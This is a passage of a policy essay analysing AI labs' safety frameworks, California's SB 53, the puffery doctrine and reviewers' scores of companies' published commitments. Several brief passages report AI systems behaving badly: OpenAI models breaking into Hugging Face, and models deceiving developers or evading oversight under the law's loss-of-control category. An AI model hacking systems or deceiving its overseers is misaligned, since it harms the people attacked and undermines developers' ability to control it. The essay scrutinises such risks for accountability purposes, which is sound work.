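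Anthropic also led its audience to the broad reading. The 2025 version opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception is in footnote 17, on page 13. Journalists took the promise at face value. Billy Perrigo of *TIME*, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the old policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without the right protections. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, four months before the company republished that opening sentence. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release, but the early discussion had already given Anthropic reason to word the sentence more carefully.

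The evidence that Anthropic retreated when challenged is mixed. It never used the footnote. It withdrew the promise openly, before a model had forced it to choose, which was better than keeping an impressive sentence and reinterpreting it later. But afterwards Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn", and its announcement described the policy as having always been a "living document". Both remarks make the old promise sound weaker than Anthropic had let it sound for two years.

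Anthropic could easily have moved the footnote into the opening sentence, to say that it would pause unless a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. The promise would have been less impressive, and perhaps put less pressure on other companies to copy it. That is a real drawback for a company that wanted to set an example, but it is a poor reason to let readers believe the promise was stronger than it was.

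### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version, in December 2023. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards applied, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or below. The framework made no exception for the conduct of competitors.

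The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and replaced the rating after safeguards with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also added a permission. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

- first confirms rigorously that the risks in the world have changed
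- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's old footnote in two ways. OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI also set a minimum level for its safeguards, although that level is low if the rival has hardly any. Anthropic's footnote set no minimum, but it did oblige the company to lobby for regulation. In both cases the lab judges whether the conditions hold, and OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause.

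OpenAI does not appear to have published the framework rewrite it announced in August 2026, so the April 2025 text still stands. The company has adopted new security and monitoring rules through blog posts. Some are stricter than the framework, but readers have to work out for themselves which parts of the old text still apply.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. The sentence on the extreme case makes no exception for what competitors do: signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

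Several signatories have since written policies that are looser than this.

| Signatory | Policy | What became of the promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Delay is a duty only with a clear lead, or when all close competitors are careful |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "Halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards, but it may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
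| Google | February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| xAI | August 2025 | Thresholds that it "may utilize" |

Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments. Version 3.4 does not mention them. On a plain reading, version 3.4 is hard to reconcile with those commitments, because it allows Anthropic to go ahead with a model whose absolute risk is high if Anthropic can argue that other companies' models make the world about as dangerous anyway.

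The signatories can point out, however, that the Seoul text also lets them change their approaches as the science develops, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic published both at length. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it can judge a risk tolerable and never reach the point where it must stop. The pledge to world leaders was therefore weaker than its most quoted sentence, and its signatories can comply with its wording while dropping what most listeners would have thought they had agreed to. It did help to make safety frameworks normal, and that effect has lasted. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted one.

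### Can a revisable promise bind anyone?

Sceptics argue that if a company can change a promise whenever it likes, the promise restrains it only while it would have done what it promised anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people rely on commitments precisely for when conditions turn unfavourable. Habryka suggested that Anthropic should stop saying it is "committed" to things and say it is "intending" to do them.

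The reply is that revising a commitment takes effort and loses trust. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. Anthropic had to persuade its board and publish its reasons. The change drew headlines such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and some people who had trusted the company no longer do.

Both sides can be right, because a lab will keep a promise only if keeping it costs less than revising it. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking or rewriting a safety rule would cost a lab $200 million in lost trust, staff and customers. The lab will obey the rule if that means a $50 million delay, but will rewrite it if obeying means a two-year pause that costs $20 billion. A revisable promise can therefore produce moderate effort, but it will probably fail when a lab most needs restraining.

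Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it activated ASL-3 safeguards, as its policy required. It had built new filters to comply, and says it did so at reasonable cost. Other promises might have required a long halt, and Anthropic gave those up before they applied.

But a lab may also restrain itself without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Mowshowitz had written in the spring that if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about it. Whether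 this pause meets that condition depends on its length and its cost to the company.

It is also narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commits Anthropic to stop only if the company itself changes its mind. Its policy sets no condition for ending a voluntary pause, so customers and critics have to wait for the company to tell them when the pause is over.

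## Voluntary policies and the separate texts written for the law

Until 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked little more than its reputation. Since 1 January, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and obey it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document to satisfy regulators and kept their older policies as voluntary ones. A promise in the newer document may therefore have legal force while a stronger promise in the voluntary policy has none.

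### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

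The company must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results.

SB 53's main section, available as Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also bans frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks either. Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

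The ban on misleading statements about risk applies wherever a company makes them, so a lab can't escape it by moving a claim from its legal framework to a voluntary policy or a blog post. But a promise is not false merely because the company later breaks it, so a lab that sincerely promises to pause and changes its mind a year later has probably made no false statement.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers can incur them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue limit. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the September 2025 analysis by the legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement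 will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The July 2025 draft of the bill would have made developers describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The committee also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law has neither requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that even the July draft "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a lab can probably satisfy the weaker final version with a fairly general text. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS likewise found that the strictest state bills across the country failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

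New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The EU's Code of Practice is one way to comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Signatories must write and implement a safety and security framework and share it with the European AI Office. They must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

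### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its legal text on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic said the text would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. That policy would continue to describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

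The two texts define harm very differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic leaves the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to its compliance documents. If an unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack that killed 60 people, the attack would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall far short of the voluntary policy's definition.

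The voluntary policy is firmer on safeguards than the compliance framework. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first version. An outsider could prove a breach of this promise by showing that the current filters were weaker than that version. The compliance framework also sorts models into tiers of risk, but Gallagher reports that it attaches no binding safeguards to them. She calls the framework vague, discretionary, and "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy.

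Her description of the legal text is probably fair, but the voluntary policy also leaves Anthropic plenty of discretion, especially over when it must delay a model. The voluntary policy is stricter about amendments. It requires Anthropic to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its legal framework and the reasons for it.

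Gallagher's most serious charge is that Anthropic wrote a separate text to comply with the law instead of submitting its voluntary policy. In December 2025 that policy still contained the promise to pause. If Anthropic had used it as its SB 53 framework, the promise would have had legal force from 1 January. This would have mattered if a model's capabilities had exceeded what its safeguards could handle that winter. But the law would not have stopped Anthropic from deleting the promise in February, because a company can amend its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification, which Anthropic did anyway.

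In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The word "quietly" is accurate, since the law prevents a company from changing its framework in secret. But a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the law prevents companies from abandoning their commitments at all.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

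OpenAI's second document followed on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said it included practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new framework would apply the relevant parts to particular legal duties. OpenAI also wrote in the new framework that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

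| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts | Only far larger disasters | Roughly the levels in California's law |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control in general |
| A model at the top level for cyberattacks | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No duty specific to that level |
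| Use inside the company | Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use of some models | "In some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No such permission |

OpenAI's claim that its voluntary framework goes beyond the law is therefore true of the duties it sets but not of the harms it covers. The legal text covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, although some of the extra coverage is limited. For example, OpenAI calls its work on harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

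The two texts differ most in what a tier requires OpenAI to do. In the legal text, OpenAI describes the top cyber tier almost exactly as the Preparedness Framework defines Critical, the rating OpenAI gave Astra. Under the voluntary framework, a model at that level triggers the promise to halt. In the legal text, OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also says that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for further development, which implies, but doesn't directly state, that one with unacceptable risk may not. OpenAI never defines "acceptable" in the text.

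OpenAI also has discretion over whether a model has reached a tier. It says the decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is a sensible way to read conflicting test results, but the attorney general would find it very hard to prove that OpenAI had failed to make such a judgment. OpenAI says elsewhere that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This describes past practice and does not promise the same in future, although it sounds like a rule of caution. OpenAI also says it "may" ask outside experts for input, which leaves it free not to.

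The legal text is more definite about procedure. OpenAI must assess the framework at least once every 12 months. It must also present material changes to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. The changes go to the committee "for oversight", so it is unclear whether the committee can reject them. Still, the fixed deadlines improve on the Preparedness Framework, whose text dates from April 2025.

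For European purposes, the published document is only a summary of a safety and security framework that regulators see, so part of its thinness may be innocent. In California, however, OpenAI has named the same document as the framework that SB 53 requires.

The change of document could affect future disputes. When critics said in February that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California law, they relied on a clause in the Preparedness Framework about misalignment safeguards. The new legal text has no equivalent clause, and if OpenAI did the same thing today, it could argue that the state can enforce only the newer document. The attorney general could reply that the Preparedness Framework still counts, whatever OpenAI calls it, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The attorney general could also cite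 OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices. No court appears to have settled the point.

The wider coverage has already given critics a new commitment to enforce. In September 2026 the Midas Project said OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That category is in OpenAI's legal text but is not one of the three tracked areas in its Preparedness Framework. Critics who call the legal texts thin are right about the safeguards, but OpenAI's text also created an obligation that its voluntary policy lacked.

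### Why enforcement might make promises smaller

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a specific promise but not for leaving it out of its framework. Suppose one lab's framework contains 20 specific promises and another's contains five, and each promise has a 5% chance of being accidentally breached each year. The first lab can expect one violation a year and the second lab one every four years, even if both are equally careful. A lawyer at the first lab would advise it to move 15 of its promises into a voluntary document, or to replace them with a sentence about "appropriate" measures. Gallagher predicts that companies that write their own rules "will converge on the weakest rules".

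Her argument is in some tension with her other claim, that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, which she reports was valued at $730 billion. A fine too small to make a lab keep a promise is also too small to make it delete one. The argument works only if a finding that a lab broke the law would hurt it much more than the fine. This is plausible, because such a finding would produce bad headlines, worry large customers and help anyone suing the company over the same conduct.

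The timing of Anthropic's document fits both Gallagher's theory and Anthropic's own reason for writing separate texts, which is that regulators in California and Europe require particular subjects and definitions, and a policy covering them all would be long and unfocused. Anthropic's best-known retreat, dropping its promise to pause, is also poor evidence for the theory, because the promise was in the voluntary document and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping it included competition. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", with or without a law. The evidence therefore suggests that legal enforcement pushes specific promises out of the enforceable text, but it does not show that the law makes labs promise less overall.

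Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, defends laws that leave the content of labs' safety policies open. As Gallagher summarises his view, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. He has a good case, since a legislature that had fixed a list of tests in 2023 would now be requiring labs to run tests that nearly every new model passes. A vague law can also be the only kind legislators are able to pass, and SB 53 at least established that a lab has to follow the commitments it publishes.

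Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she thinks the regulated companies shouldn't either. Her model is US accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal agency supervises it. This would answer much of Ball's objection, because technologists would still write the standards, though not for their own employers. No such body exists for AI. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company whose framework requires little should pass easily.

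### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, its global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law, writing that it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

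The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Under the statute, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that leaving out such attacks was a mistake. The state is investigating anyway, and on 29 September the attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

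Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said stricter rules might create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, but could also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The present law would offer little such protection, because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI would still have an advantage over its large competitors, since it had already begun paying for this kind of monitoring.

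OpenAI's request also bears on whether enforcement leads companies to promise less. When legislators write a specific duty into the law, every large developer has to meet it, and no company can avoid it by writing a vaguer framework. Anthropic (2026) made a similar request in June, proposing that the law require frontier developers to test for certain catastrophic risks, disclose the results and submit to a public regulator that can act on them. Both companies seem more willing to accept strict duties when their competitors have to accept them too. But OpenAI could add its new monitoring rules to the Frontier Governance Framework without waiting for California, and SB 53 would then require the company to follow them.

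### Puffery

Even where the law forbids misleading statements, a company can argue that its words were puffery, the legal term for praise so vague or exaggerated that a reasonable person would not rely on it. A café can claim to serve the best coffee in the world without proving it, but it can't call the coffee organic if it isn't.

In consumer law, courts and regulators ask how a reasonable customer would understand a statement and whether it would affect a decision to buy. They usually treat a claim as factual if someone could test it, as with a number, a named feature or a comparison on a stated measure. A vague slogan can also acquire a definite meaning from the specific claims around it. OpenAI's statement that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in one test is clearly factual. "Most aligned model yet" would probably be puffery by itself, but that is harder for OpenAI to argue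 when it prints the slogan above a set of test results.

Securities law applies a similar test to statements made to investors. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna after its share price fell on news that federal regulators had found serious compliance failures and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and its code of ethics stressed integrity. A federal appeals court in New York ruled for Cigna. It held that the statements about compliance were too tentative and generic for a reasonable investor to rely on, and it called the code of ethics a textbook example of puffery.

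The judges contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour environmental teams without disclosing that these were failing to prevent serious pollution. In 2014 the same court had allowed the shareholders' suit against JinkoSolar to proceed, because a company that describes its precautions in such detail gives investors a reason to feel safe.

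OpenAI's statement in its legal framework that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" resembles Cigna's statements. OpenAI's September rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a security alert is a false alarm, is closer to JinkoSolar's. A lab therefore takes a greater legal risk when it writes the more informative sentence, and SB 53 creates the same incentive to be vague. The comparison is most relevant to Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public and could face investors' suits over false statements of fact in that filing.

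A lab could probably raise the puffery defence under SB 53 too, because the law bans only "materially" false or misleading statements. It would have more trouble if it had said that it followed its framework when it released a particular model, because that is a statement of fact. The attorney general could try to disprove it by comparing the lab's conduct with the framework, but would have little to compare if the framework required only "appropriate" safeguards.

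## What reviewers found when they scored published promises

Loose promises make it hard to compare a lab's conduct with what it wrote, but researchers have tried to do this for many companies at once. OpenAI scored 83% in one 2025 study and 33% in another. The scores differ mainly because the first study measured whether companies could show they had acted on a set of promises, while the second measured how much companies had promised.

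### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, but nobody was responsible for checking that they kept them. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included "red-teaming" models (deliberately attacking them to find dangers) and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

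The promises covered less than they seemed to. The first seven companies limited them to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose next model fell short of GPT-4 could have argued that the promises did not apply. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The companies also said they intended to follow the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. SB 53 now covers some of those issues, so it is unclear how many of the promises still apply.

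Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in the White House's own words and answered them for all 16 companies. They accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had had only five months to act.

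| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

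Both figures for security come from Wang and colleagues, and they differ because of Palantir. The researchers list Palantir among 11 companies with no points for security, but their table of scores shows it with all three points. The average is 17% without those points and 23% with them, and security is the weakest topic either way.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about its methods would keep its security promise and still score zero on it. Some high scores may reflect promises that were easy to keep. The original seven companies averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

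### Phrases the scorers had to interpret

Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and question separately. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. With only two possible answers, chance alone would have produced some of that agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments, and some of it on the uneven detail in companies' documents. They wrote more specific criteria as they went along, and several of these decided who got the point:

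- "Protecting children": they gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Had they judged the overall effect of Meta's conduct, it might well have lost the point.
- "Empowering trust and safety teams": they looked for a named team with adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Anthropic failed despite describing safety as a goal of the whole company.
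- "Advancing AI safety research": they did not count Adobe's research on fairness as safety research, so Adobe got nothing. This is debatable, because the title of the same commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination".
- Helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact": they required a sustained programme that covered all four, and no company passed.

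Each of these decisions moves a company's total by only 3.3 percentage points, but a decision about watermarking had a larger effect. Anthropic made no models that produce images or audio, so the researchers gave it all four watermarking points by default. Without those points, it would have scored 20 out of 30 (67%) and tied with Amazon and Meta. If the researchers had left the four questions out of its total, it would have scored 77%. Default points also raise the average watermarking score, which is 92% overall but 84% among the eight companies that make such models.

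Wang and colleagues also rejected some companies' claims that they had complied. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited that material under public reporting, but for information sharing they counted only exchanges that went beyond public disclosure. Meta's reading was possible, since the commitment refers to sharing "among companies and governments" without requiring secrecy, but it would make the commitment nearly redundant because another one already covers publishing. Meta still got three of the four points for information sharing.

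Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. The researchers did not award a point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Salesforce therefore scored 0% for third-party reporting instead of 50%.

### Twelve safety frameworks

The second group worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments. The reviewers judged each company only on its framework, ignoring system cards, research papers and everything else it had written.

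The reviewers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risk, and supervises the people who make those decisions. Each score is one of seven values, from 0% if the company does not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment is exemplary.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still included the promise to pause, so Anthropic's narrow lead may not apply to the current version.

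Stelling and colleagues concluded that discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", preserves a company's flexibility but limits what outsiders can hold it to. They accept that this may be pragmatic while nobody knows which safeguards will work. They had decided in advance to score "we may consider" lower than "we will", so the low scores partly reflect their method and are not evidence that discretion is harmful. The scores still show how common discretion is, and that it tends to appear at the most important points, including decisions to pause development.

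Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers see what a change of wording did to a score.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI research accelerates substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | It accelerates substantially "from historical rates" | Definition of thresholds and acceptable risk |
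| xAI | A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" | Escalation and information sharing |
| xAI | External teams test the safeguards | Vetted outsiders may see unredacted versions of xAI's publications | Outside checks on safeguards |

In each case, a reader could more easily have caught the company breaking the earlier promise than the later one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might have kept or even strengthened its internal practice. Without a published reason for the change, outsiders could not tell whether it had.

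Other phrases scored badly because it was unclear what would satisfy them. Meta got 10% on one criterion because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". Google DeepMind got 10% on another because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that succeed.

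Two commitments can also get the same score when one is much more binding than the other. On promises to stop development when safeguards fall short, OpenAI got 50% for "halt further development", and xAI got 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. The researchers marked OpenAI down for not covering models already in use and called xAI's promise heavily hedged. Both criticisms are fair, but only OpenAI could break its promise, because xAI's "may" doesn't require it to shut anything down.

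The reviewers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge any score, but they gave no figure for how closely they agreed. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then checked the results until disagreements were "minimal". Readers can't tell from this which phrases the reviewers disagreed about.

### Do the borrowed standards fit?

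Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But some of the criteria are easy to adopt from other industries. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, although banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them quickly.

AI companies would find it harder to adopt the rule that they should state, as a probability and a severity, the most risk they will accept. Engineers can estimate how often a pump in a power station fails because thousands of similar pumps have run for decades. Nobody has comparable records for an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. No company met this standard, and the researchers suggest that the methods it needs may not exist yet. A lab could raise its score by inventing a probability, but the added precision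 would make its framework less honest.

To separate what is impossible from what companies have not done, the researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best
 score achieved by any company on each criterion. The ceiling was 54%, three times the median. For supervision and accountability, it was 75%, against a median of 20%. G42, for example, commits to a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework, and Naver says it will test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

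This is useful evidence that clearer wording was available, since someone in the industry had already published it. It is weaker evidence that the wording would have been easy to adopt. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. A company far from any dangerous threshold can easily promise strict measures because it may never have to take them.

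### The indices of 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, which cover conduct and research as well as promises. They saw evidence up to 3 June, including questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

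| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety framework (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |

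The order of the companies is fairly stable, but their scores depend almost entirely on the scoring method. A press officer at Anthropic could truthfully cite 80% or a B-, while a critic could cite 34%. The framework grades do not independently confirm SaferAI's results, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The experts did their own grading, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed.

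The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and its experts complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute also called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". But it had to assume that companies' official reports were true, so its view of their practice depends partly on their own accounts.

Trackers that follow promises continuously can catch changes sooner, if somebody maintains them. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but according to the institute, two well-known trackers, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, had not changed since September 2025. Watchtower compares particular releases with the wording of a framework, and Gallagher refers readers to it for a full analysis of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Checking releases this way is slower than scoring a whole document, but it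 comes much closer to checking whether a company kept a promise.

On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a newer index that ranks models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It does this without considering companies' promises, so a company that had promised nothing could come first. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. It covers only one kind of safety, and doesn't measure whether a lab would halt a dangerous training run.

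### Scores as evidence of dual-reading language

The 117 disagreements are the closest these studies come to measuring wording that supports two readings. The measure is imperfect because two people can also disagree about whether a blog post is good enough evidence for a promise they both understand. Even a real ambiguity would not show that a company had led the public to the more ambitious reading, and none of the reviewers asked what ordinary readers thought the promises meant.

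The companies' own progress reports come closer to showing a narrow reading in use. In its report, Meta counted publishing as information sharing, and so chose the reading under which it had already complied. Nothing suggests that Meta had earlier told the public anything different, so this doesn't show a company retreating to a narrower reading when challenged.

Reviewers who read only documents can also misjudge a company in either direction. Google DeepMind's framework scored slightly below Meta's, partly because its phrasing was looser. But AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, so Google's promises may understate what it does. Promises can overstate what a company does too. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A reviewer scoring only the clarity of that commitment could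 still have given it full marks.

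## How to write a commitment that an outsider can check

Reviewers who score a lab's promises sometimes disagree about what the lab promised, even when they have the same evidence. Auditable wording solves this problem, because independent reviewers would reach the same verdict from that evidence. Sometimes reviewers agree on the promise but have too little published evidence to judge whether the lab kept it. To solve this, the lab also has to promise to publish the evidence.

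### The parts of a checkable promise

A complete promise has ten parts, and leaving one out gives the lab a way to avoid the rest.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody has to decide. OpenAI's promise to help a rival gives no one the job of estimating how close the rival is |
| Which models | A lab can treat a much stronger version as the old model, as Google at first did with Deep Think |
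| The trigger | Readers disagree about whether the duty has begun, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex |
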